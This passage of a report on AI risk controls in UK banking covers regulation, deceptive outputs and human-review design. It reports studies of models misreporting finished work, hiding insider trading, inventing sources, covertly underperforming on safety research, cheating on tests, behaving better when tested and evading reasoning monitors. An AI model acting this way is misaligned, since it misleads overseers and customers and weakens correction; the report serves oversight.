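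The Paypers noted that the FCA's October 2026 examples include understanding supplier concentration and reliance on a single model. On 2 September 2026, the FCA had published a review of how firms were using and preparing for frontier AI, the most capable models, in cyber security. The Bank of England published a companion article on the tools and controls that firms put around such models. Mondaq's *Frontier AI And Cyber Resilience* highlighted the idea, from the two publications, that a software layer coordinating several tools can reduce early dependence on one model or vendor. Such a layer makes switching easier but adds another component that can fail.

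Mondaq also highlighted the problem of how much of its own information a firm should give a model. To find weaknesses in a bank's systems, a model may need details that would be very useful to an attacker, so the bank has to trust whoever runs it. Neither publication created new requirements. *The Bank, FCA and HM Treasury joint statement on Frontier AI models*, published earlier, told firms to be able to identify, monitor and manage the outside software and services connected to their networks, including open-source software.

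From 18 March 2027, new rules will also require firms to report operational incidents and their material third-party arrangements. Mondaq's *Operational Resilience* explained that larger firms must send a first notification within 24 hours of deciding that an incident is reportable, or four hours for payment providers. An incident is a disruption to a service for an outside user, or a compromise of the availability, integrity, confidentiality or authenticity of that user's data. The complaints failure doesn't clearly fit this definition, because the service ran without interruption and the customers' data may have been accurate while the tool drew the wrong conclusion from them.

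The new rules also don't require firms to report near misses, although the FCA said in October that incident reporting would extend to significant near misses involving AI. The FCA will presumably have to change the rules or explain how it interprets them.

### Which suppliers the regulators oversee directly

A bank can prepare for its cloud supplier to fail, but it can't do much about hundreds of other firms losing that supplier at the same time. Parliament created the critical third parties regime in 2023 to address this risk. The Treasury can designate a supplier whose failure could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. The Bank of England, the PRA and the FCA can then gather information from the supplier, investigate it, and make and enforce rules on the resilience of its critical services.

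The Treasury was slow to use its power to designate critical third parties. The regulators' rules took effect in January 2025, but a year later the Treasury had designated none, and the Treasury Committee urged it to bring the main AI and cloud companies into the regime before 2027. The first four designations took effect on 13 July 2026: Amazon Web Services EMEA, Google Cloud EMEA, Microsoft Ireland Operations and Oracle Corporation UK. On 17 November the Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3, Wraight (2026) reported in *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*. The UK had therefore designated nine suppliers by early December. The EU had designated 19 under its equivalent law, according to National Law Review's *HM Treasury Designates Four Critical Third Parties to the UK Financial System*.

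The committee wanted both cloud providers and a specialist AI company to be designated. The nine companies chosen include cloud providers, but none is mainly a developer of AI models. Banks get some AI models through the designated cloud companies, but oversight covers only services that are systemic for finance, which may not include those models. Mondaq's *UK Designates First Technology Providers Under The Critical Third Parties Regime* notes the committee's view that the government may need to designate specific AI firms as their use in finance grows. The case for this will be stronger if banks come to depend on two or three models for payments or lending. At present, banks use AI agents mostly for internal work, and many could probably manage without them for a few days.

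Designating the developer of the complaints tool would help somewhat, because the regulators' rules require designated suppliers to manage changes to their systemic services carefully and to tell affected client firms about serious incidents. A bank might then get more warning of an update, but it would have to act on that warning. The regulators would check the developer's resilience, not whether the tool rejected valid complaints at one bank. Only the bank has the complaints, the customers' records and the duty to treat those customers properly, so it would still need to count the rejections on Wednesday.

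## Wrong and deceptive outputs, and what automated checks miss

Counting rejections would catch the fault in the overnight update to the complaints tool because it changed the number of rejections. Many faults don't change any total, so the bank's dashboard may still look normal when a chatbot invents a fee, agrees with a customer's bad plan or reports work it never did.

### Four ways an output goes wrong

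A bad prediction is a wrong estimate of something uncertain. For example, an insurer's model might predict that 2% of the homes on a new estate will flood within ten years, when 9% do. The developers adjusted the model until its estimates fitted past claims, so it learned whatever separated flooded homes from dry ones in those records. If the records contain few homes built since engineers diverted the local river, the model will apply the pattern of the older homes to the new ones. The insurer can only see the error across a group of homes, because one in fifty should flood even if the 2% estimate is right.

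An invented fact is a false statement that the model presents as if it had looked it up. For example, a customer asks whether she can withdraw money early from a fixed-term savings account. The chatbot says she can if she gives up 90 days' interest, but her account doesn't allow early withdrawals. Developers first train a language model to predict the next words in a huge collection of text. Plenty of savings accounts do charge 90 days' interest, so the chatbot's answer is a likely sentence, and this training doesn't reward the model for checking which account she holds. Later training can make the problem worse if it gives marks for right answers and none for "I don't know", because guessing then scores better. Mills warns that a model may misread a policy term in this way, or support a decision that the firm can't back with proper evidence.

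Researchers use the term sycophancy for a model's tendency to lean towards what the user seems to want. Suppose a man of 61 tells an assistant that he has done his research and is moving his whole pension into one company's shares, and asks for help with the form. The assistant praises his decisiveness and explains the form correctly, but never mentions the risk. This can happen because developers commonly train models on people's ratings of answers, and people tend to rate agreement highly.

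The data a bank uses to train a model further may also affect the model's honesty. *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (2025) reports tests of a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, before and after extra training on flawed material. The model gave sycophantic answers to 11.6% of one test's questions before the extra training, 18.6% after training on subtly insecure computer code, and 7.0% after training on severely insecure code. These percentages are consistent with five, eight and three answers out of 43, and differences that small could be chance. The rate for all types of dishonesty combined rose more steadily with insecure code, from 21.1% to 25.6% and 27.8%, but hardly changed with flawed mathematics. These results give a bank some reason to retest a model's honesty after training it on the bank's old letters, but the bank can't predict from them how the model's honesty would change.

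A deceptive output misleads its reader about facts, or about what the model did and why, in a way that serves the goal the model was pursuing or trained for. Suppose a bank asks an agent to check 300 customer files for proof of address. The agent opens 260, fails to open the other 40, and reports that all 300 are complete. Its developers may have rewarded it in training whenever its report passed an automatic test, and that test may have checked only for the word "complete" beside each name. NIST, the US standards agency, calls this problem "reward hacking", where a model finds a solution that earns a high reward but that its developers didn't intend.

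### What "deceptive" assumes about intent

Calling the agent's report deceptive means that its false statements favour the agent's goal. It doesn't assume that the agent is conscious or wanted to fool anybody. The bank could check for this by counting errors in both directions. An agent that had merely muddled its records would probably also have listed some finished files as unfinished, so forty errors all in the agent's favour are hard to explain as a muddle. The bank could also give the agent full credit for honestly reporting that it couldn't open a file, and see whether the false reports stop.

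The invented withdrawal charge also misleads a saver, but it serves no goal beyond producing likely text, so it isn't deceptive in this sense. The boundary is blurry, though. Engadget's *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing* describes a model that couldn't find some earnings figures for a Californian county, made them up and presented them as coming from a legitimate source. Like the charge, the figures were invented, but the false source also made the task look finished.

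A model's intent helps predict what it will do next, but it makes no difference to a customer whose file nobody opened, or to the bank's duties to her. A model that overclaims out of habit will probably keep doing so in the same visible way, while one that plans around its overseers might change its behaviour when it detects that it is being monitored. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) uses "scheming" for a model that appears to share its developers' aims while secretly pursuing others. OpenAI found behaviour consistent with this in controlled tests, but said the most common failures were simpler, such as pretending to have finished a task.

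### From an inside tip to false claims of compliance

In the best-known financial example, a 2023 simulation, Jérémy Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, set up GPT-4 as a trading agent at an imaginary firm. They put it under pressure with messages about poor results, then gave it a colleague's tip about an unannounced merger. Although the agent had information that management disapproved of insider trading, it usually made the trade and then hid the real reason from its manager. Nobody had instructed or trained it to deceive. But the researchers had designed the scenario to encourage the trade, so the result showed that a model could do this, not how often one would at a real firm. GPT-4 is also several generations old.

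*ReguSim* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested current models by giving each one $100,000 of imaginary money and three decisions a day for ten days, under one of five sets of trading rules. The instructions asked for good returns within the rules, maximum profit, or profit while avoiding detection, and described the trader as either conservative or aggressive. A separate program checked every order against the rules before executing it.

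| Model | Orders the program rejected | Orders that broke a trading rule | Sessions with no orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 8.9% | 8.0% | 42.5% |
| Claude Fable | 11.5% | 11.5% | 10.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 18.9% | 11.8% | 17.2% |

Astra's low rejection rate is partly due to inactivity, because a session without orders counts as having no rejections. The rate was 14.6% with aggressive instructions and 3.2% with conservative ones. Instructions to avoid detection made no consistent difference. The simulation had no other traders, so it did not measure how such orders would affect a market.

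Some of the rejected orders were understandable mistakes, since the instructions left out details that the program used, such as which shares the trader had bought that day. An order from an older model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, is harder to excuse. Its output noted that a share had risen 15.4%, well beyond the daily limit of 10%. The model then tried to sell 900 shares at that price, while describing the order as compliant with all the rules. That might be deception, or the model might have failed to apply the rule to its own order. *Representation Signatures and Risk-Feedback Alignment in LLM Trading Agents* (2026) found that even placebo feedback could make a trading agent sound more aware of risk. An agent's written explanations may therefore be a poor guide for a bank to how the agent handles risk.

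*TradeTrap* (2025) describes earlier tests in which hostile prompts led models giving financial advice to conceal material risks or give harmful guidance. These tests show what an attacker can get out of a model, but they are poor evidence of how it will answer ordinary customers. A customer asking about a pension may get a bad answer just because he sounds sure of himself.

### Covert underperformance and cheating

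On 4 November 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra did worse work on some AI safety research without telling its users. *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, an article on the Chinese technology news site IT之家, describes the test. OpenAI's researchers took identical code and changed only the names, comments and documentation, so that one version looked like safety research and the other like work on making models more capable. Astra completed about 10% of the items on a hidden marking list in the safety version and about 16% in the other. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol showed almost no gap.

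The gap fell from 6 percentage points to 5 when the researchers left out the runs in which Astra openly refused, and to 4.7 when they left out those in which its written reasoning contained a decision to hold back. It fell to 0.75 points once they had left out every run with even a brief ethical doubt in the reasoning. So a monitor that searched the reasoning for an explicit decision to hold back would have missed most of the effect.

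OpenAI found no evidence that Astra was strategically obstructing the research, and thought excessive caution was the most likely explanation. One automated grader in Astra's training had scored quiet withholding higher than a refusal or a full answer, but OpenAI couldn't establish that this caused the behaviour. Astra's conduct can still count as deceptive, because it misled researchers about what it had done in a way that training may have rewarded.

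Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, pointed out that an instruction to be careful made the performance gap 50% larger. A bank could easily run into this if its compliance team asked a model to write fake money-laundering transactions to test the bank's controls, and told it to be careful. Nobody seems to have shown that models hold back on such work, but it resembles the tasks on which Astra did. If the model quietly produced only easy cases, the bank would conclude that its controls were excellent.

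Cheating on tasks is easier to measure. On 1 December, the security company Gray Swan (2026) launched a public tracker that includes a test of how often agents resort to reward hacking. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* listed the rates across 25 scenarios as 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself, though it also does private evaluations for AI labs.

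Other tests found quite different cheating rates. On CheatBench, a test from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, the rate was 11% for Opus 5.5, 75% for Gemini and 78% for Grok, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model 'cheats'*. The *Reward Hacking Benchmark* found rates between 0% and 13.9% across 13 models. Its shortcuts included skipping verification steps, which would concern a bank using a model for identity checks. These rates depend heavily on how tempting the testers make the shortcuts. Gray Swan and CheatBench agree more closely on how the models rank than on how often they cheat.

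Asking the agent whether it cheated doesn't seem to be a reliable check. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reported that all five models cheated in cyber security tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute, and that when asked afterwards, they called it wrong less than half the time.

A model that rarely cheats can still give dishonest reports. GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest cheating rate on Gray Swan's test, but Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quoted OpenAI's finding that it was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting its work. OpenAI had already cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because that model was less reliable at explaining what it had done, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*.

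### How far laboratory results apply to a bank

A bank can't work out how often its own agents will mislead it from these percentages alone, because not all ordinary tasks offer a shortcut. Suppose a bank's agents do 5,000 tasks a day and a tenth of those tasks offer a shortcut. The bank would get 4 dishonest results a day at Gray Swan's lowest rate and 314 at its highest. If only one task in a thousand offers a shortcut, it would get one dishonest result every 25 days at the lowest rate and about three a day at the highest. The bank knows its own tasks, so it is better placed than Gray Swan to estimate what share of them offer a shortcut.

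Laboratory tests may also make a model look more honest than it is, because it may behave better when it recognises a test. Apollo Research reported that special training cut the rate of covert actions by OpenAI's o3 model from 13% to 0.4%, but cautioned that the model's awareness of being tested might explain part of the fall. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of such awareness than GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes failures that the company's earlier tests had missed and that it saw only once its own staff were using a long-running model.

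A study summarised in oracore.dev's *Rogue AI Incidents 2025–2026* found 698 apparent cases of scheming or similar behaviour in more than 180,000 transcripts that users had shared on the social network X. People tend to share conversations that startle them, so the count cannot show how common such behaviour is in real use.

A bank can get a more useful number by hiding 200 files, each missing a document, among the agent's ordinary cases and counting how many the agent reports as complete. If it reports none as complete, the bank can be about 95% confident that the agent's true error rate on such files is below 1.5%, provided the agent can't tell which files are the test.

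### What automated checks catch and miss

An automated check might be a fixed rule, a statistical model or a second language model that reads the first one's output. Its main advantage is that it can cover all of a chatbot's conversations and apply the same test to each. If a chatbot has 5,000 conversations a day and a person needs two minutes to read each, reading them all would take about 22 full-time staff.

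Automated checks work best on faults that someone has already described clearly. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) found that a language model was highly effective at spotting cheating by coding agents in unambiguous cases. Fixed rules can work even better. In ReguSim, the program blocked the DeepSeek order because it compared 15.4% with 10% and ignored the explanation. Language-model monitors can still miss cases, so careful users treat their counts as minimums. NIST had people confirm each case of successful cheating that its search tool found, but warned that the tool could have missed others. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave the same warning about its own monitor.

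Fluent false statements are much harder to catch. Suppose a saver with £110,000 asks a chatbot whether all her money would be safe if the bank failed. The limit on protected deposits rose from £85,000 to £120,000 in December 2025, but most writing about the limit gives an older figure. The chatbot tells her that £25,000 is at risk, so she moves it to an account that pays less interest. The answer is polite, specific and easy to read, so it passes any check on tone, banned phrases or clarity. A second language model may also approve it, because it learned the old figure from much the same text.

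Asking for sources doesn't always help. In another case from OpenAI's disclosures, which Engadget also described, an agent had the right answers to a question about lakes but couldn't provide the required web citation, so it uploaded its answer to the internet and cited that. A program that checked only whether the cited page existed and matched the answer would have accepted the citation.

A language model that monitors another can also be swayed by how evidence is presented. Luo and colleagues asked models to judge orders that the program had rejected, and Claude Fable accepted more of them when it could read the trader's justification. An explicit instruction to check reduced the error. In a separate test of whether models could spot market manipulation, replacing traders' revealing names with neutral ones lowered detection scores by 8 to 18 percentage points, which suggests that the models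 had relied partly on the names.

Rules also miss harms that nobody anticipated. Suppose a customer asks a chatbot how to give her nephew access to her account, and adds that he is typing for her because she gets muddled. The chatbot gives correct instructions. The bank's list of warning signs covers bereavement, illness and debt, but not a relative typing for the customer. A member of staff would probably notice the nephew's involvement, but only if someone read the conversation.

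Training can also make monitoring less effective. If a monitor lowers a model's score for visible cheating, the model may learn to stop cheating or to cheat less visibly. In some tests, OpenAI found GPT-6.2 Astra better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors of its written reasoning. A bank that buys a model doesn't control that training. It is safer for the bank to check an agent's report against the bank's own records of which files the agent opened than to look for signs of dishonesty in the report.

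### The arithmetic of shared errors

A bank might add a second check, but the benefit depends on how often the two checks miss the same errors. Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 wrong answers in a month, and each check misses 20% of them. If the two checks' misses are unrelated, the second misses 20% of the 200 wrong answers that the first missed, so 40 get past both, or 4% of the total. But those 200 may be unusually hard to spot. If the second check misses 60% of them, 120 get past both, or 12%.

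In that case, the second check can still have an overall miss rate of 20%. It misses 120 of the answers that the first check missed and 80 of the 800 that the first caught, so testing each check separately would not reveal the problem.

If two checks have the same miss rate *m*, the share that both miss is *m*² + *r* × *m* × (1 − *m*), where *r* is the correlation between their misses. This correlation is 0 if the misses are unrelated and 1 if the checks always miss the same answers. If each check misses 20%, both miss 4% when *r* is 0 and 12% when *r* is 0.5.

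A correlation of 0.5 between errors is realistic for leading language models. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to pick the better of two answers, several hundred times. The models were right 91% to 93% of the time. But their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. On a second set of questions, about safety, the models were right 71% of the time on average, while their majority vote was right only 68% of the time.

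*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern among more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. This 60% is a rate of agreement, so it doesn't support the 60% miss rate in the example above. More accurate models, even from different companies, made more similar errors. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that mistakes became more alike as models improved. Better models make fewer mistakes, but a bank that uses one to check another may catch a smaller share of those that remain.

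### A person or a different machine

The case for human review is that people learn from different things than language models do, so they should make different mistakes. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) provides decent evidence that they do. It compared the judgments of 416 people and two AI models on 3,957 items, such as whether an agent's plan was unsafe. Groups of three people were right 62.5% of the time and one of the models 65.3%, but the people were right on 12.7% of items where that model was wrong. Errors correlated at 0.41 between people and models, and at 0.60 between the two models.

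With the 20% miss rate from the example, 10.6% of wrong answers would get past both checks at a correlation of 0.41, and 13.6% at 0.60. Adding a person would therefore catch about 30 more of every 1,000 wrong answers than adding a second model. These figures are only illustrative, because the people and models in the study were wrong much more often than 20% of the time. They suggest that human review helps but would still leave a bank well above the 4% expected if the two checks were independent.

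The advantage can be larger. In *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026), people and four AI models tried to spot fake images offered as legal evidence, a task much like an insurer's check on photographs of a damaged car. The models tended to be right on the same images, with correlations of 0.66 to 0.84, while the correlations between people and models were only 0.26 to 0.34. But the advantage can also be smaller, as *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) found that human and AI errors were quite strongly correlated on one forecasting benchmark.

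Some cases are probably hard for everyone. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes a 1980s experiment that ran a million tests on each of 27 independently written versions of a program. The versions failed on the same tests much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. The paper recommends that before adopting a model, hospitals use their own cases to measure how much the errors of doctors and AI overlap. A bank could do the same by taking 500 answers it knows are wrong and counting how many get past both the reviewer and the software.

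However, human reviewers may add little to automated checks. A reviewer on her two-hundredth transcript of the day might miss 60% of the errors the software let through, in which case she adds no more than a second model with the same blind spots. The participants in Shi and colleagues' study also corrected fewer of the AI's errors when they had AI help. Software doesn't get tired, and some of it fails in very different ways from a language model. A reviewer may remember the deposit limit as £85,000 herself, but a simple program that compares every limit in the chatbot's answers with one up-to-date figure would catch that error every time.

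But a different kind of model may still make the same errors. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, studied Jev, a model that returns only probabilities, not text. When language models judged the cases on which Jev was most confidently wrong, they repeated its answer 96% of the time, compared with about 50% expected if their errors had been independent. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026), however, several language models together found 83.3% of planted errors, while the best single model found 71.6%. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between leading models and small open ones, though the small ones were wrong far more often. In Luo and colleagues' test on market manipulation, a conventional detector trained on labelled examples outperformed language models using the same evidence.

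The source of a check's information seems to matter most. The deposit-limit program uses a figure that the chatbot didn't, whereas a second language model mostly relies on similar training text. A reviewer who sees only an AI summary of a case has little to add, but one who opens the original file or rings the customer may learn something that no model had. For facts the bank can look up, the program is usually the better second check, though it wouldn't help the customer whose nephew is typing.

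## How a human review step is built

To catch a nephew who is typing for his aunt, a bank has to send the conversation to a member of staff who can see the customer's own words, has time to read them and has the power to block the nephew's access. A bank can get any of these wrong and still truthfully say that it has a human in the loop.

According to Lewis Silkin, the FCA warns in its October 2026 examples that adding human review does not automatically reduce risk. The FCA appears to have seen firms come to rely on manual checks and feel safe while faults in the model or its governance remain. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reports that the firms the FCA considers responsible define human oversight clearly and decide beforehand what will trigger escalation. According to National Law Review, they also train the people who oversee the models. Mills had also called for "a clearer account"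 of what human oversight involves, as staff move from making decisions to monitoring them. Each firm still has to work out how many cases a reviewer can handle and how long each one needs.

### What happens to one case

Suppose a self-employed plumber applies for an £8,000 loan. The lender's model wrongly treats a quiet January in his bank statements as a permanent fall in income and recommends refusing him, but an underwriter can overrule it.

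A reviewer sees a case only if something triggers a review. The lender might send her every applicant with an irregular income, every refusal above £5,000, or every score close to the cut-off. The last trigger needs no extra data, but it fails when the model is confidently wrong. *Its Still Not Magic* (2026), a report from the IFoA, the UK professional body for actuaries, describes AI outputs that are useful, confident and wrong at the same time. If the model wrongly gives a self-employed plumber a 20% chance of default and the cut-off is 8%, his score is too far from the cut-off to trigger a review. A trigger based on a fact the lender can look up, such as self-employment, would send his case to the reviewer.

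If the reviewer's screen shows the 20%, the word "refuse" and an AI-written summary that mentions "declining income", she can only check whether the summary supports the recommendation, which it does. She needs the statements themselves, going back more than a year, to see that the applicant's income dips every January and then recovers. It may also help to hide the recommendation until she has formed her own view, because people tend to accept a suggestion once they have read it.

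An underwriter with 240 cases in a seven-hour day has 105 seconds for each. If reading the statements for one case takes five minutes, she can do it for at most 84 cases. A lender that gives her 240 has in practice decided that she will skim, even if its written policy requires a full review.

Overruling the model shouldn't take an underwriter much more effort than agreeing with it. If agreeing takes one click, but overruling takes a form, a manager's signature and ten minutes that count against her hourly target, she will overrule only when she is very sure. The lender could ask for a short reason either way, though this takes up time on the cases where the model is right, which are usually the majority. The opposite risk is that underwriters overrule good recommendations on a hunch, or go easier on applicants they find sympathetic, so somebody should review the overrides too.

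A useful record of the review includes the model's recommendation and version, the documents the underwriter opened, how long she took, her decision and her reasons. The lender can later add whether the borrower repaid. A record that only lists 240 approvals, eight seconds apart, will weaken the head of lending's case when the FCA asks what reasonable steps she took.

The rate at which reviewers overrule the model is harder to interpret. If they overrule it in none of 10,000 cases, either the model is excellent or nobody is checking. The lender can find out which by mixing in some decisions it knows are wrong and seeing whether reviewers catch them.

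Doubtful cases can go to a senior underwriter, but the underwriter also needs a way to report the model's repeated mistakes to someone who can change or restrict it. The lender should decide in advance how many similar corrections, perhaps five in a week, oblige that person to act. If the underwriter corrects the January error for nine tradespeople in a week, those nine get a fair decision, but the model keeps making the same error for people whose cases never reach her. Unless she can report the error, her work can create the false comfort that the FCA warned about, because her corrections make the model look more accurate than it is.

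### Choosing which cases a person sees

When a person must approve every case, nothing takes effect until she agrees. Only this arrangement puts every error in front of someone beforehand, but it is slow and expensive, and a reviewer who finds 99 good outputs in every 100 may stop checking carefully.

Reviewing only flagged cases is much cheaper, but any error the flagging filter misses goes straight to the customer. With random sampling, people check a fixed share of outputs picked by chance, which gives a fair picture of how often the system goes wrong.

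A second reviewer decides the same case again. This helps most when the second reviewer doesn't know the first reviewer's decision, and helps little if both rely on the same misleading summary. Each may also take less care because the other is reviewing the case too.

In a review after the event, reviewers check outputs that have already taken effect. This works well where the firm can put things right, for example by refunding a fee or reopening a complaint, but it can't recover a payment that a fraudster has already spent.

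Firms can combine these arrangements, and a reasonable starting point for five common uses might be:

| Use | Before the output takes effect | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Lending | An underwriter decides flagged cases, such as irregular incomes; two people decide very large loans | Random sample of both approvals and refusals |
| Complaints | A person approves every rejection | Random sample of upheld complaints |
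| Fraud alerts | The bank holds flagged payments until an analyst decides | Random sample of released payments, plus every payment that a customer later reports as fraud |
| Suspicious activity reports | A person decides whether to send each report | A second reviewer re-examines a random sample of the alerts that the bank closed without a report |
| Customer chat | Staff take over flagged conversations | Random sample of transcripts |

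In lending, someone has to reread the sample of refused applications, because a wrong refusal never leads to a missed payment that would reveal the mistake.

Firms have time to approve complaint decisions, because FCA rules generally give them eight weeks to send a final response. The bank in the earlier example received 400 complaints a day and rejected 160. At 15 minutes each, checking the rejections takes 40 hours a day, or about six members of staff. Checking the other 240 would take another 60 hours and would mostly find mistakes that cost the bank money rather than the customer. Checking a sample of them is still worthwhile, since the bank may have upheld a complaint but offered too little.

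Fraud analysts have less time. Since October 2024, banks with reasonable grounds to suspect fraud have been able to hold an outgoing payment for up to four business days, which is long enough to ring the customer. But wrongly holding a payment can do harm, for instance by delaying a house purchase, so analysts have to work through the queue quickly. Nobody can review a card payment while the customer waits at a till, so software approves or declines it and people review the results later.

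Firms send suspicious activity reports to the National Crime Agency when they suspect money laundering. Staff pass their suspicions to a nominated officer, who decides whether to send a report. Software can rank alerts and draft the text, but the officer still has to decide whether there is a suspicion. Reviewers can't simply call the customer to resolve an alert, as a fraud analyst would, because revealing that a report exists can be a criminal offence. Customers won't complain that a firm failed to report them, so the firm may not find out what it is missing unless someone rechecks a sample of closed alerts.

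In customer chat, people expect an answer within seconds, so having a reviewer approve each one first would defeat the purpose. Firms have to rely mainly on flags to trigger human review. The Paypers gives the example of a chatbot with a live list of vulnerability signals, which works only as well as the list. A reviewer who finds the nephew typing for his aunt in a random sample of transcripts is too late to stop him getting into the account that day, but she can add "someone else is typing" to the list and have the bank ring his aunt.

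### One day's queue

Suppose a bank's AI produces 10,000 outputs in a day, and 100 of them are wrong. A filter flags 268 outputs for review, of which 70 are wrong and 198 are right. Reviewers catch 80% of the wrong outputs they see.

| What happened | Wrong outputs |
|---|---|
| A reviewer saw the output and stopped it | 56 |
| A reviewer saw the output and missed the error | 14 |
| No person saw the output | 30 |
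| Total | 100 |

If a filter flags a share *f* of a model's wrong outputs and reviewers catch a share *c* of those, the share that gets through is 1 − *f* × *c*. When the filter flags 70% and reviewers catch 80% of those, 44 of every 100 wrong outputs get through, including 30 that even perfect reviewers would miss because the filter never flagged them. A bank that measures only its reviewers will report an 80% catch rate, although the filter and reviewers together catch 56%.

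At two minutes per output, the flagged queue takes about nine hours, which is one full-time reviewer and part of another. The review also delays the 198 customers whose flagged outputs were right. Reading all 10,000 outputs would take 333 hours, or about 48 reviewers. If they still caught 80% of errors, they would stop 80, so the bank would be paying about 46 more people to stop 24 more errors. They might catch a smaller share, because only about one in a hundred of all outputs is wrong, compared with one in four flagged outputs, and it is hard to stay alert for something so rare.

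A second reviewer for the flagged outputs would add about nine hours. If she caught 80% of the 14 errors that the first reviewer missed, she would stop 11 more. Those 14 are probably harder to catch than average, so half, or 7, may be more realistic. Nine hours is fairly little time for that improvement, but she would not see the 30 errors that the filter never flagged.

The bank could look for those 30 errors by sampling the 9,732 unflagged outputs. A 3% random sample would be 292 outputs, which is more work than the flagged queue. It would contain 0.9 of the errors on average, so even reviewers who caught every error in the sample would average only about one more a day. On four days in ten, the sample would contain none.

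Checking a random sample of unflagged outputs stops very few errors, but it is a good way to estimate how many the filter misses. Every unflagged output has the same chance of selection, so the share of errors in the sample tends towards the share among all unflagged outputs. Over 20 working days, the bank would check 5,840 outputs and expect about 18 to be wrong, or 0.31%, from which it could estimate that the filter misses around 30 errors a day. The bank could not learn this from the flagged outputs, however carefully people read them, because the filter selected them for being unusual.

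The estimate is rough. By chance, the month's sample could easily contain from 10 to 27 errors, so the estimate of errors the filter misses could range from 17 to 45 a day. The bank also has to allow for errors its reviewers overlook. If they miss a fifth of the errors in the sample, they will count about 14, and the daily estimate will be 24. A larger sample would narrow the range but wouldn't correct for the errors reviewers overlook.

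During those 20 days, 600 wrong outputs got past the filter. The sample contained 18 of them, and the other 582 reached customers unreviewed. Sampling reduces errors only if somebody acts on the errors reviewers find. If five of the 18 give the old limit on protected deposits, the bank can write a rule to catch that mistake in future, search the month's outputs for it and contact the customers who received it. If reviewers only correct those five, they will find about as many next month.

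Sampling is also slow to reveal a change. If the filter's misses doubled overnight to 60 a day, the daily sample would contain about two errors instead of one. But the sample already contains two or more errors on nearly one day in four, so the bank might need weeks to be sure that misses had risen. It would do better to watch daily totals for sudden changes and use the sample to find what the totals don't show.

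### When the queue outgrows the reviewers

If the same bank's outputs rise to 50,000 a day and it hires nobody, the filter flags 1,340 and reviewers have 24 seconds for each instead of two minutes. A better model may not solve this. If the error rate fell from 1% to 0.2% but the bank found ten times as many uses for the model, it would have 200 errors a day instead of 100. This supports Mills's view, which Freshfields (2026) quoted, that capable models still need controls and human oversight "as more is delegated to them."

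Firms at the Bank of England's roundtables raised doubts about having a human in the loop, but they don't seem to have supplied figures on how many cases reviewers handle (Bank of England, 2026). The closest evidence on volume comes from the AI Consortium's meeting on 9 February 2026, where members thought that keeping a human in the loop might become "increasingly strained" as firms adopt agents and move AI from the back office to market-facing work. One member said that as adoption grows, the number and types of errors may become difficult to detect.

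In June, AI Consortium members said that firms rely widely on a human in the loop even though this may not be practical in every context. *Agents of Change* (2026), a report by the technology trade body techUK, lists human oversight at scale among the challenges firms are working through.

These are the views of people who know the industry, mostly about what might happen. Some of them also sell or run the systems and would save money if firms needed fewer reviewers. The evidence would be much stronger if a few banks published how many cases each reviewer handles in a day and how many planted errors reviewers miss as their caseload rises.

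Reducing human review could save a firm a lot of money. In The Business Times' *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, Wei You Pan, an executive at the database company MongoDB, cited a McKinsey finding about a bank's AI customer-service agent. Human oversight made up 70% to 75% of the agent's variable running costs, and language model charges made up 20% to 25%. Halving the review would therefore cut variable costs by more than a third, compared with little more than a tenth from halving the model charges. These figures are second-hand and cover one agent, so they may not apply to lending or complaints. But they suggest that managers looking for savings will consider cutting review first.

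The most common response is to reserve human review for the cases that matter most. Regulation Tomorrow (2026) reported that the safeguards listed in the FCA's September review of firms' use of frontier AI in cyber security included human approval for higher-risk actions and limits on what a model may do. Pan would decide which cases need a person by the effect on the customer, the money at risk, how easily the firm can reverse the action, and how uncertain the case is. He would want a person to review a rejected loan or a large transfer to a new recipient, but perhaps not to check an agent that gathers documents within tight limits. Freshfields similarly describes sound practice as oversight that fits each use's materiality, risk, autonomy, complexity and explainability.

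Focusing human review on high-risk outputs is sensible, but it can miss customers with small problems. If an agent overcharges 50,000 accounts by £4 each, no single case looks worth a reviewer's time, but the bank has taken £200,000 it wasn't owed. Low-risk outputs therefore still need sampling, or some check on their total effect.

Firms have also proposed moving some of the review work to software. One member of the AI Consortium suggested in February that firms may need to monitor the parts of a system in real time, not only its final output. In a bank's complaints tool, one part might find the relevant policy, another recommend a decision and a third write the letter. If the first part fetched last year's policy 300 times, the letters could still all read well, but a simple program could spot the old policy. The bank would need to see what each part is doing, and a supplier may not give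 it that access.

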